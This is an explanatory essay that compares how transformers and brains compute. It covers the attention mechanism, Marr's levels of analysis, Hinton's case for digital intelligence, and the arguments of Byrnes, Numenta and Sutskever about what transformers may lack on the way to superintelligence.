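# Do transformers reason in a new way compared with brains, and would that help AI reach superintelligence?

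## Transformers, brains and what would count as a new mode of reasoning

A transformer is an artificial neural network that processes a sequence, such as a passage of text, through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the sequence can take in information from other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) presented the design as a better way to translate between languages, and nearly all leading language models now use it.

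The transformer's inventors did not model it on the brain. Artificial neural networks do have roots in neuroscience, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell as a logic device that either turns on or does not. But attention, the operation that defines the transformer, came out of work on translation. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, an intern in a Montreal laboratory, was trying to build a neural network that translated English sentences into French with Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio. Quanta Magazine's *Is 'Attention' the Essence of Intelligence?* (2026) dates the present wave of AI from that project.

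Researchers disagree about whether transformers reason differently from brains, and whether a difference would help AI reach superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every field. Some think the difference is an advantage, some think it is a handicap, and others think it doesn't affect how far AI can go. They disagree partly because "reasoning differently" can mean several things, and people on opposite sides often have different meanings in mind. Telling these meanings apart requires some knowledge of what transformers and brains do.

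### One forward pass

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one. The first English-to-German transformer had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. Each new token takes one forward pass, a single run of the input through all the layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes these steps formally.

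If the input is "the cat slept" and each word is one token, the model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers) learned in training. The 2017 model used 512 numbers per token. Attention on its own ignores word order, so the model adds a second vector to each embedding to mark the token's position.

Next comes attention, which has nothing to do with attention in the psychological sense. At every position the model multiplies the current vector by three matrices of weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets and that people loosely compare to the strengths of synapses. This gives three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. The names suggest a search: the model matches a query against the keys and retrieves a blend of the values. To score a match it takes the dot product of query and key (multiply the entries pairwise, then add up) and divides by √d, where d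 is the number of entries in a key. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. For all positions at once, the formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values as rows, and the product QKᵀ contains the score of every query against every key.

Suppose that for "slept" the scores after division are 2 for "cat", 1 for "slept" itself and 0 for "the". Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and then divides each result by their total, 11.11. The weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "slept" and (1, 1) for "the", the output at the third position is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1), or (0.76, 0.33). The vector for "slept" now contains a good deal of information about the cat. Real vectors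 are much longer, and nobody picks the numbers by hand.

The division by √d matters for training. If the entries of queries and keys vary independently around zero with a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of d, so scores tend to be larger in magnitude the more entries the vectors have. The 2017 model had d = 64, so it divided scores by 8. Without the division, the scores in the example would have been 16, 8 and 0, and "cat" would have received a weight of about 0.9997. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that at such extremes the gradients, the signals that guide each change to the weights, become too small to be useful.

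The attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 apply only to this input. The model computes new ones for each input, while the weights in its matrices stay fixed after training. The same network can therefore route information differently for different sentences.

A layer runs several of these operations, called "heads", in parallel, each with its own matrices, because a single head would average everything into one blend. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. In models that generate text, a mask also stops each position from drawing on later ones by setting their scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into zeros. "Slept" can therefore draw on the earlier word "cat", but not the reverse.

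After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately, so no information moves between positions at this stage. In the 2017 design, the network expanded each position's 512 numbers to 2,048, replaced the negative ones with zero and reduced the result back to 512. It uses the same weights at every position but different weights in each layer.

The model adds the output of each step to the vector that went in, rather than replacing that vector, so each layer updates a running total that passes up through the stack. Engineers call this the residual path. The original translation model had six layers to read the source sentence and six to write the translation, while large models today have a single, much taller stack.

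After the last layer, the model turns the final vector at the last position into one score for each token in its vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token, usually with some randomness. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that only this last step involves chance, and that the forward computation is deterministic.

### Feeding the output back

The software appends the chosen token to the input and runs the next forward pass. This loop makes chain of thought possible, in which the model writes intermediate text and uses it as input before giving an answer. Reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering.

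Within one forward pass, information moves up through the layers and never returns to an earlier one, so the number of layers limits the serial depth, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. A harder question gets the same number of layers but can get more tokens, each of which brings another pass through the stack. In practice the software keeps the keys and values from earlier passes to save time, but it could recompute all of them from the text, so whatever a model carries forward in its reasoning is a function of the words so far. A later section on complexity theory covers how much power a model gains from generating tokens in a loop.

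Older recurrent networks read one token at a time, updating an internal state at each step. Vaswani and colleagues gave two reasons for dropping recurrence. First, a recurrent layer needs as many consecutive steps as there are tokens, whereas an attention layer handles all positions at once, which suits chips that do many multiplications in parallel. Second, a recurrent network has to preserve information from a distant word through every step in between, while attention links any two positions directly. Their smaller transformer trained in 12 hours on eight graphics processors.

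The drawback of attention is that it compares every token with every other, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the computation. Verdict's *Could Sparse Attention become the future of generative AI?* explains this problem and describes designs that skip most of the comparisons. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one such design in late 2025, and others have spread among Chinese models with downloadable weights. "Transformer" therefore refers to a family of designs whose details keep changing, though attention remains at their core.

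Training and use are separate phases. During training, the model predicts the next token in a huge quantity of text, and a procedure called backpropagation calculates how each weight should change to reduce the error. Developers then normally freeze the weights. A fact that a user mentions in conversation can shape the answer because it is in the input, but it does not change the weights. The standard arrangement therefore does not provide continual learning, which is the ability to change long-term knowledge during use without losing earlier knowledge.

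### The brain in the same terms

The brain's units are neurons, cells that receive signals through branching fibres called dendrites and send out brief electrical pulses called spikes. A unit in a transformer produces a number on every pass, but a neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, is silent most of the time. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* gives its firing rate as about 0.1 spikes per second. Spikes consume most of a neuron's energy, so firing rarely saves energy.

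The number of neurons in the human brain is less certain than textbooks suggest. The usual figure of 86 billion is based on four male brains, according to Goriely (2024) in *Eighty-six billion and counting*. The only other study Goriely could find used the same technique on five elderly women and gave an average of 67 billion. Allowing for sampling error, the two studies support averages from 61 to 99 billion. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* places about 16 billion of the conventional total in the cortex, but also lists counts from roughly 7 to 32 billion.

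Comparing the number of neurons with the number of artificial units can mislead. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) describes training an artificial network to reproduce the input and output of one neuron. The network needed five to eight layers and, in most versions, about 1,000 units. This measures how hard a neuron is to imitate with this kind of network, but it doesn't establish that the brain uses all of that complexity in thinking.

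Neurons also come in many kinds. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* sorted more than three million cell nuclei, sampled from three human brains, into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters by gene activity. Neurons were especially diverse in the midbrain and hindbrain, regions beneath the cortex. A transformer layer, by contrast, repeats a few kinds of unit, which come to do different jobs only because training gives them different weights.

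Brains are also wired differently from transformers. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reconstructs a piece of mouse brain with more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, in which a single neuron can have thousands of connections. König and Negrello (2026) stress in *The neuroscience of transformers* that cortical circuits are densely recurrent, with many loops formed by sideways connections and feedback from higher areas to lower ones. The thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, can supply as few as 10 to 15 percent of the synapses on the cortical neurons it connects to, so most of their input can come from elsewhere in the brain. Chemicals called neuromodulators also change how whole circuits behave, and a standard transformer has no counterpart to them.

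Synapses change throughout life, some within moments and some over years, and the brain has no moment at which training stops and use begins.

All of that is established, apart from the exact counts. We still have only theories about what the circuits compute when a person follows an argument, and about what determines which synapses the brain strengthens. König and Negrello propose, as a hypothesis to test, that parts of the cortex do something like a transformer's attention. A later section examines their proposal.

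The position with transformers is nearly the reverse. Engineers can write down every operation and, if they have access to the model, read every weight. Yet *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that knowing the training objective, data and architecture is not enough to predict all the abilities that emerge. The attention formula specifies how information can move, but what a trained network does within those limits is an empirical question. Anyone comparing how brains and transformers reason is therefore comparing two systems that are only partly understood.

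### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a British neuroscientist, ran into a similar problem in the 1970s. He had published a theory of the cerebellum that treated it as a large, simple memory for motor skills. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) recalled the disappointment of finding that the theory, even if right, did not explain how to program a mechanical arm, because it described the cells but not the task. To fix this, he proposed explaining any information-processing system at three levels.

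Marr's example was a cash register. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why. It adds, and addition is the right operation because the order of the goods should not affect the bill, a refund should cancel a purchase, and so on. The algorithmic level concerns how it adds, including the notation it uses for numbers and the procedure it follows to get from the prices to the total. The implementation level concerns which physical parts carry out that procedure.

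The levels constrain each other only loosely. A child who adds from right to left, carrying digits, may be following the same algorithm as the register, with neurons in place of wires. Two programmers built a machine out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays noughts and crosses by a standard method that cannot lose. But some algorithms suit some materials better than others. Marr observed that a brain has about 10,000 times as many connections as cells, because nerve fibres can grow in three dimensions. The conventional computers of his day had only about as many connections as gates, so they tended to work serially.

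Marr used the scheme to answer the objection, still made in other forms, that computers cannot do what brains do because brains are parallel and computers are serial. He replied that the distinction belongs to the algorithmic level, because a parallel program can be rewritten as a serial one, though not necessarily the other way round. This reply works if the question is what a machine can compute given unlimited time. It is weaker when speed matters, as it does for superintelligence, since a system that needed a century for each inference would be of little use even if its inferences were sound. Marr's qualification also matters for transformers, which do a great deal in parallel within each pass, because some problems may have steps that must be done one after another.

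*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to AI. The top level is the objective, such as predicting the next token, and the ideal solution to it. The middle level is the representations and procedures the model has learned, and the bottom level is the artificial units and weights. The paper also reports objections to the scheme. One is that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, because they have no program separate from their connections. Another comes from some psychologists, who would add a level for the architecture on which the algorithms run. This extra level is useful for transformers because it separates the attention formula from any algorithm, such as one for solving logic puzzles, that training may build on it. From here on, "hardware" means the chips, which are below the units and weights.

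### Four claims that people run together

Using the levels, we can split the statement that transformers reason in a new way into four claims, each of which could be true without the others.

One claim is that transformers and brains compute different functions, so one can correctly answer some questions that the other cannot answer by any method. This is the boldest claim, and testing it requires specifying the resources each system has. A transformer's abilities depend on whether it is limited to one forward pass or can use a long chain of thought, just as a person's ability to do sums depends on whether they have paper.

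A more modest claim is that transformers reach the same answers by different algorithms. Marr thought errors were the best clue, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. He and Tomaso Poggio concluded from experiments on human depth perception that the brain does not use their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes, although the algorithm performed the right computation. Ku and colleagues describe similar tests on models that take in images. The models easily find a target that a single feature sets apart, but when only a combination of features distinguishes it, they get worse as distractors are added. People show the same pattern, which Ku and colleagues take as a sign that both people and models process many items in parallel and mix up the features those items share. This match is only suggestive evidence, since two different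 algorithms can have the same weakness.

The third claim concerns learning. Transformers learn by backpropagation, mostly from text, and then stop, while brains keep changing. This doesn't imply that they reason differently. The child and the register may add in the same way, even though the child learned to carry digits at school and an engineer built the procedure into the register.

Transformers clearly run on different hardware from brains. Of the claimed differences, this one reveals the least about reasoning, as the Tinkertoy machine shows. But hardware affects speed, energy use and whether a system can be copied, which may matter a good deal to what AI can achieve.

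Strictly, only a difference in functions or algorithms counts as a new mode of reasoning. Differences in learning or hardware matter here when they produce such a difference, or when they bear on superintelligence in some other way. Whether two algorithms count as different depends on how finely they are described. Two people doing the same long division are using different algorithms if the description is detailed enough. A brain and a transformer are using the same one if the description is only "combine the context to predict what comes next". A workable rule is to count two algorithms as different when they would lead the systems to get different problems wrong, or when their time and effort would grow differently as the problems get harder.

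### Tracing a difference to its source

Even a difference that passes this test may have little to do with transformers as such. It can come from the architecture (the fixed plan of units and connections), the learning rule (broadly, including the training objective and when learning stops), the hardware, or the scale (the size of the network and the amount of data and computation that went into it). To find out which, we can change one factor and hold the others steady, at least in a thought experiment.

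A weakness that people don't share may come from a model's training rather than its transformer architecture. Ku and colleagues discuss a test in which researchers asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, to count the letters in a list. It was correct 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 percent of the time when the answer was 29. No person who can count has that weakness. The researchers had predicted it from the training objective alone. A system that learns to predict text should do better when the answer is a common string, and "30" presumably appears in writing more often than "29". This reasoning doesn't depend on attention, so it would apply equally to a recurrent network with the same training. The explanation still points to the learning rule, although the percentages are no guide to current models.

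The same exercise sorts several differences that come up repeatedly in the debate.

| Difference from brains | Source | Reason for the classification |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass has a fixed number of steps in series | Architecture | A recurrent network on the same chips could go on looping |
| Knowledge in the weights does not change during use | Learning rule | Developers choose to freeze the weights; attention does not require it |
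| Exact copies can run on many machines at once | Hardware | Any network on digital chips has this property |
| A model takes in more text than a person could read in a lifetime | Scale | A small transformer with little data lacks this advantage |

The sources partly depend on each other. Attention replaced recurrence partly because it made better use of parallel chips, and the faster training made much larger models practical. Some of AI's gains from scale are therefore due to how well the architecture suited the hardware of its time.

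The classification also matters for superintelligence. If an advantage comes from digital hardware, little of it is due to the transformer, and a later design without attention will keep it. If a handicap comes from the architecture, engineers can try to remove it by changing the design, for instance by putting loops back in. A handicap from digital hardware would be harder to remove, because every network on such chips would share it.

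## The case that digital networks are a better kind of intelligence than brains

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, is the best-known defender of the view that digital networks have an advantage over brains. Hinton helped introduce backpropagation, and for 50 years he assumed AI would work better the more it resembled the brain, but he changed his mind in 2023. At a panel that October, transcribed by CBMM (2023), a research centre at MIT, he said digital networks were "probably just a better form of intelligence that couldn't evolve". He thought they used so much energy that they could exist only if people built them.

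Hinton had changed his mind during his last years at Google, while looking for a way to run large language models on about 30 watts, roughly what a brain uses, instead of something like a megawatt. In Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a podcast interview, he said that he never got this to work but came away with a new respect for digital computers. His argument therefore starts from hardware and has little to do with attention.

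### Mortal computation

Digital computers need a lot of power and very precise manufacturing, because every component has to settle reliably into one of two states. In return, exactly the same model can run on physically different machines, as Hinton points out in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*

Analog hardware computes with continuous physical quantities instead. Suppose a voltage represents a neuron's activity and a conductance (how easily current flows) represents a weight. The current is then the product of the two, so the circuit multiplies them in one step. A digital circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers by long multiplication combines 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of bits. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of a lecture at Queen's University in Canada, gives the reduction in bit operations as roughly 256-fold.

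But no two analog devices behave exactly alike, so weights learned to suit the quirks of one device will be wrong for any other. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the knowledge dies with the hardware. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) describes the same trade-off for brain-inspired chips, which could be much more efficient but couldn't transfer what they had learned to other chips.

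Brains are mortal in this sense because each person's neurons respond a little differently and are connected differently, so a complete list of one brain's synapse strengths would be useless in another. With a digital network, someone can save the weights, scrap the computers and load the same network onto new ones. Hinton calls such networks immortal, although they last only as long as someone keeps a copy of the weights.

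### Learning in many places at once

Exact copying also lets a network learn from many sets of data at once. Engineers can put the same weights on thousands of machines and give each machine different data. Each copy calculates a change to every weight, and then all the copies apply the average change. If a weight is 2.4 and four copies calculate changes of +0.3, +0.1, 0 and 0, the average is +0.1, so all four copies set the weight to 2.5.

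A little algebra shows why this works. Let w be the shared weights, η the size of the learning step and Lᵢ the error of copy i on its own data, with equal amounts of data for each of n copies. In the simplest form of training, the new weights are

w − η × (1/n) Σ ∇Lᵢ(w) = w − η × ∇[(1/n) Σ Lᵢ(w)]

where ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. The two sides are equal because the average of several gradients is the gradient of the average. The copies therefore make the same change that one machine would have made after going through all the data alone, which would have taken it n times as long. This holds only if the copies start each step from identical weights. If they study alone for a long time, they drift apart and averaging becomes a rough approximation, which is why Hinton describes them as doing a tiny bit of learning between exchanges.

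A physicist writing in Korean disputes this picture in OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"). The physicist objects that today's chatbots do not update their weights as they talk to users, and that copies on different machines do not compute exactly the same results, because of rounding and the order in which chips carry out operations. Updates from two copies may also move the same weight in opposite directions.

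The objection about chatbots is correct and important, since this kind of sharing happens during training, not while the models are in use. The other two objections are weaker. Training tolerates small rounding differences, and when copies disagree about a weight, the average is the right compromise for their combined data.

But Hinton overstates the result when he compares the copies to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. Suppose one copy in 10,000 encounters a new fact, and its update would raise a weight by 0.1, while the other copies' updates would leave that weight unchanged. The averaged update raises the weight by only 0.00001, so probably no copy has learned the fact. Engineers can compensate by taking larger steps, but steps that are too large make training unstable. Averaging is therefore a poor way to spread a fact that only one copy has seen,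 though it works very well for learning what recurs across an enormous amount of training data.

### A hundred bits against a trillion

People have to share knowledge through language, which Hinton argues is slow. In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he estimated that a sentence contains about 100 bits and that two people talking are lucky to transfer 10 bits a second. A year later, in a podcast quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies of a digital network with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their changes.

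By those figures, one exchange carries as much information as ten billion sentences. A person speaking at 10 bits a second would need about 3,200 years without a pause to say them. Hinton describes copies of a model exchanging trillions of bits every second.

His ratio is an illustration rather than a measurement, and it varies from talk to talk. In the 2025 interview, digital networks were "billions of times" better at sharing information, but the abstract for his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol that same month has "millions". Stellar Moments' summary of another of his lectures compares a billion bits with 100, a factor of ten million.

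A bigger problem with the comparison is that a weight update cannot contain more information about a text than the text itself. Hinton puts a word at about six bits, so a copy that has just read a million words has taken in around six million bits, even if it then sends out a trillion. Sending the words instead would take far less bandwidth. The update helps the other copies because they don't have to process the text themselves. A person can hand a colleague a book in a second, but the colleague still needs a week to read it. Skipping that work is a large advantage for digital networks, but the size of the advantage is closer to the number of copies than to Hinton's billions.

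Hinton compares human teaching to distillation, a method he worked on at Google in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. A human teacher produces sentences, and the student adjusts the connections in their brain until they would have said the same thing. Distillation between digital networks provides a richer signal. A student model can be trained on the probability its teacher gave to each of, say, 32,000 possible next tokens, whereas a human student usually hears only the word the teacher chose. Even tiny probabilities are informative, because they can show that a BMW is more like a garbage truck than like a carrot.

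### Packing knowledge into connections

Hinton also suspects that backpropagation is a better learning rule than whatever the brain uses. In an interview with Scott Pelley, quoted by Digital Scholarship, he said the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots held far more knowledge. He inferred that they had "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". Elsewhere he says they hold thousands of times more knowledge than any one person. If they held even 1,000 times as much, with a hundredth of the connections, they would hold 100,000 times as much per connection.

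That number shouldn't be taken too seriously. It covers the sort of knowledge that people write down, while many of the brain's synapses are used for seeing, walking and recognising faces, and nobody has a common unit for comparing the two.

The brain and the model also differ in how much they have to learn with each connection. A 70-year life lasts about 2.2 billion seconds, so a brain with 100 trillion synapses has roughly 45,000 for every second of experience and little need to store knowledge compactly. A language model has to fit an enormous amount of text into relatively few weights. It may store knowledge densely for that reason, whether or not its learning rule is better than the brain's. A fair test would give both systems the same experience and the same number of connections, and nobody knows how to run it.

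Hinton is unsure how the brain learns. He told Sana's interviewer that it must be getting gradients somehow, since learning without them is much worse, but that whether it does so by approximating backpropagation is a "big open question". If it does, the gap between the brain's learning rule and backpropagation may be small. In writing, Hinton claims only that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* offers some support, reporting that many brain-inspired learning rules suit analog chips but are not necessarily competitive with backpropagation on digital ones. But researchers invented these rules, and the brain's own may not be among them, which leaves this step with less evidence than any other in Hinton's argument.

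### How much of this is due to the transformer

A recurrent network on digital chips would also have every advantage described so far. In about 2011 Hinton and two graduate students, Ilya Sutskever and James Martens, trained such a network to predict the next character in Wikipedia, and it worked well enough to amaze them. It was already digital, immortal and trained by backpropagation, but it was small. In the Sana interview, Hinton said that transformers had "helped a lot" but that the scale of the data and computation had mattered more.

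A defender of the transformer can answer that the scale was practical only because of the design. Averaging across copies lets different machines process different passages, but a conventional recurrent network must still work through each passage one token at a time. Attention lets a transformer process all the tokens in a passage in parallel during training, so it could learn from much more text in the same time on the same chips.

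This answer is convincing as history, but it doesn't show that the advantage is specific to attention. Engineers have since designed recurrent networks that also train in parallel, by restricting how the internal state can change from step to step. These networks keep every advantage Hinton describes.

### Knowing more and reasoning differently

Hinton calls language models "alien beings", but he does not think they reason in an alien way. He believes that machines and people use similar algorithms on very different hardware. According to the University of Bristol abstract, the models understand language in much the same way as people do, and their advantages come from being digital.

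Knowing more does not imply a new way of reasoning. Someone with an ordinary brain who studied for a thousand lifetimes could answer questions that nobody else could, but might still reason the way everyone else does. So when we compare two systems' errors to find out whether they use different algorithms, we have to choose problems for which both have the relevant facts.

Hinton sees a link between how much a network knows and how well it thinks. He once asked GPT-4, which could not then search the web, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. Its answer was that both are chain reactions, because a hotter heap produces heat faster and a bomb with more neutrons produces neutrons faster. Hinton argues that a network with too few connections to store every fact separately has to store the idea of a chain reaction once and then record how the cases differ. It should therefore find many analogies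 that people have missed, including ones between fields that no single person has mastered. One good answer is weak evidence for this, since the comparison might have been in the model's training data. If Hinton is right, networks would draw far more analogies than people do, but people already reason this way.

It could still be enough for superintelligence if learning from people does not limit a network to their level. Hinton allowed in the 2025 interview that it might, but he also described an old experiment in which he trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after making half the labels wrong. The trained network's error rate was 5 percent or less. This makes sense if the wrong labels are random, because the right answer appears on half the examples of a digit and each of the nine wrong answers on fewer than 6 percent, so the right answer is still the most common label. A mistake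 that most people share would not cancel out in this way. To correct it, a network needs feedback from something other than human opinion. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, got such feedback by playing against itself. Copies of a network can also share what they learn from that kind of practice.

In 2026 Hinton has kept to his argument and drawn bolder conclusions from it. He told the Big Technology podcast in June that he believes today's models are already conscious, though the argument from copying does not depend on that claim. He had been telling audiences that AI might become smarter than people within ten years. In November, according to Gazzetta's *«Ο νονός της AI» προειδοποιεί*, he was alarmed to hear the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano say that it could happen within 18 months.

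Yet Hinton also thinks the brain has a mechanism that transformers lack, which he calls fast weights. If someone says "cucumber" unexpectedly, a listener can more easily pick the word out of a noisy recording five minutes later. He attributes this to temporary changes in synapses. Such changes suit digital chips poorly, because the chips get their speed by processing many inputs at once with the same weights. If each input changed the weights, each would need its own set. At an event in New York in May, reported by Workday, he said fast weights were what language models were missing and how the brain "manages to compete with transformers".

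## The case that transformers lack something brains have

Hinton thinks transformers lack fast weights but otherwise have a better design than the brain. Some researchers think transformers lack much more, and that nobody will reach superintelligence just by making them bigger. These researchers point out that people keep learning all their lives and can learn something new from very little experience.

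### An algorithm nobody has found yet

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, made an early case for this view in 2020, when GPT-3 was the leading language model. He argued that deep neural networks are extremely inefficient at some kinds of information processing. His example was the tree search that engineers wrote by hand for AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, so that it could look ahead through possible moves. Byrnes guessed that a generic network that had to learn this search might be a million times less efficient, because it would use parallel chips to imitate a serial computer, then use that imitated computer to imitate a parallel algorithm.

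After readers objected, he said that "deep neural networks" was too vague a category. His corrected claim was that any one architecture, together with its learning algorithm, does some kinds of processing very inefficiently. This is easier to defend, but it is presumably true of brains too. The argument counts against transformers only if they do badly at something general intelligence requires.

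Byrnes's candidate for what transformers lack was a search through generative models, which are small models that each predict what the senses or other models will do next. "Purple" and "jar" combine into a purple jar because their predictions agree, while "stationary" and "dancing" contradict each other. Understanding a scene means finding the combination that fits it best. A longer search can find a better fit, as when someone stares at a photograph for a minute before seeing the camouflaged animal. Byrnes suspected that GPT-3 had learned to approximate this search, but only as far as its layers allowed. He also doubted that a transformer could permanently learn a new concept from one good explanation.

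He had very low confidence in all this, and in 2023 he warned readers not to assume that he still agreed with it. Chain of thought has since weakened the point about layers, as a later section explains, but he has built on the point about new concepts.

By 2025 Byrnes was much more confident. He expects that language models will never scale to superintelligence, because they lack a fairly simple core of intelligence that the human cortex has. He regards the cortex as a nearly uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. The instructions for building it must fit in the genome, which has three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes. That is far too little to list the strengths of 100 trillion synapses, so people must inherit mostly a way of learning. With this same design, which changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, people went on to invent farming,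 science and computers. Byrnes guesses that the right algorithm could learn to perform at human level on a single gaming graphics card.

The genome argument shows that a compact recipe for intelligence exists. It doesn't show that the recipe is very different from deep learning, because the code for a transformer is also short, and nearly all of a model's knowledge comes from training. The claim that the algorithm could run on a graphics card is harder to believe. At one byte per synapse, a brain's connections would fill 100 terabytes, thousands of times what such a card can hold, so the algorithm would have to work with a tiny fraction of the brain's connections.

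One objection is that if such a profitable algorithm existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes answered that a simple idea can still take a long time to find, and compared it to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had not found despite a million-dollar prize. Language models might find the missing algorithm themselves. Byrnes doubted they would be more than a useful tool in the search, but he thought it mattered little who made the discovery.

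Critics also observe that several rival architectures, including modern recurrent ones, now perform about as well as transformers. If they all share a limit, attention is probably not the cause. Byrnes can accept that, because he mainly criticizes the learning algorithm.

### A hundred thousand models of the world

Subutai Ahmad is chief technology officer of Numenta, a company founded in 2005 to figure out how the brain works and apply the results to AI. He explained Numenta's theory to two Microsoft researchers in a podcast, *Will machines ever be intelligent?* (Burger, Ahmad and Fusi).

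The theory builds on the work of the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who found that the cortex repeats one complicated circuit, the cortical column. Ahmad estimates that there are roughly 100,000 columns, with perhaps 50,000 neurons in each. These figures are loose, since they imply five billion neurons, about a third of the usual estimate for the cortex. Columns for vision, hearing, language and movement have much the same structure.

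Numenta's Thousand Brains theory adds that each cortical column builds its own model of the world. One column may receive input from one degree of the visual field, and another from a patch of fingertip. Each predicts what it will sense next and sends out movement signals, and the columns then vote on an interpretation that fits all their evidence. When someone lowers a finger towards an unfamiliar table, the columns make thousands of predictions at once. The person would notice immediately if the table felt icy, even under a hand they weren't paying attention to.

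Ahmad contrasts this with a transformer, whose layers run one after another and produce a single final representation. In the brain, all the columns work at the same time, and none is at the top. Each neuron learns from its own predictions, whereas backpropagation starts from an error at the output. As evidence that the brain learns constantly, Ahmad cites a study of adult mice in which about 30 percent of the synapses in one part of the brain were replaced every four days. Most of the turnover was in weak synapses, and Ahmad thinks the brain forms them speculatively and keeps the useful ones.

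The podcast's host, Doug Burger, asked whether 100,000 small transformers, each trained on a recording of what one patch of the body sensed, could do the same job. Ahmad thought not, because columns act. If a transformer chose a different movement from the recorded one, the rest of the recording would no longer match what it should be sensing. This objection applies to training on fixed data, and leaves open whether a transformer with an environment to act in could do a column's job.

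Nicolò Fusi, the other Microsoft researcher, wondered whether the two systems were comparable at all. A transformer that is given a password and then the whole of the *Odyssey* can still repeat the password, thanks to attention, while most people would have forgotten it. Ahmad agreed that transformers can do things people find very difficult, but doubted that they needed so much computation to do them.

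The repeating circuit is an anatomical finding, but the idea that each column holds a model of the world is still a hypothesis. Byrnes, who also puts his hopes in the cortex, says that dozens of theories of its circuits contradict each other and that some rest on toy simulations. He argues that a correct and complete theory would let someone write a program that could do everything the cortex does. The Thousand Brains theory has not yet led to such a program. Ahmad expects that a system with billions of columns could be superintelligent. He points out that a mouse's columns are very similar to a person's, and that evolution produced cleverer animals largely by adding more of them. This is also an argument for scaling, though of a design other than the transformer.

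### Learning from less

Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student, co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In a November 2025 interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He said that another student who does very well after only 100 hours of practice will probably have the better career.

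A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 110 million by age 15. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has read about 90,000 times as much. These are round numbers for illustration, but even if the child heard ten times as many words and the model trained on a tenth as many tokens, the model would still have needed about 900 times as much language. Although the count leaves out everything a child sees, sight can't be the whole explanation for the gap, since people who are blind from birth also learn to speak and reason.

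Driving shows a similar gap outside language. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, compares the 50 supervised hours its writer needed to qualify for a driving test in Florida with the more than 200 million miles Waymo's driverless cars have covered, plus billions in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles. The ratio exaggerates the difference, because Waymo's total counts every trip, not just the driving its system needed to learn. A new driver has also had years of practice at seeing.

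People may learn from few examples partly because evolution built some knowledge into their brains. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But those ancestors did no algebra or programming, and people still learn both from relatively few examples. He concludes that people have a better way of learning, although he allows that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make this way of learning harder to copy. The argument is persuasive but incomplete, because people may learn mathematics using abilities that evolved for judging space and quantity.

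None of this points clearly to attention. Fusi partly blames training, because a model learning to predict text receives the right word after every guess, whereas people get feedback on few of their thoughts. Scale may matter too. By Hinton's figures, the brain has about 45,000 synapses per second of life, while a model with a trillion weights and 10 trillion training tokens has 0.1 weights per token. A network with more connections per example might learn more from each one.

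A defender of language models can reply that pretraining, the long first stage of learning to predict text, shouldn't be compared with a human lesson. A trained model can often learn a task from a few examples in its input, and Byrnes conceded in 2020 that this kind of learning was quick and flexible. Pretraining would then correspond to evolution and childhood together. Sutskever agrees that it is meant to serve as both, but he says that a 15-year-old, who has seen a tiny fraction of the data, knows less than a model and understands it more deeply. Text is also finite, so developers can't keep adding more of it to make up for inefficient learning.

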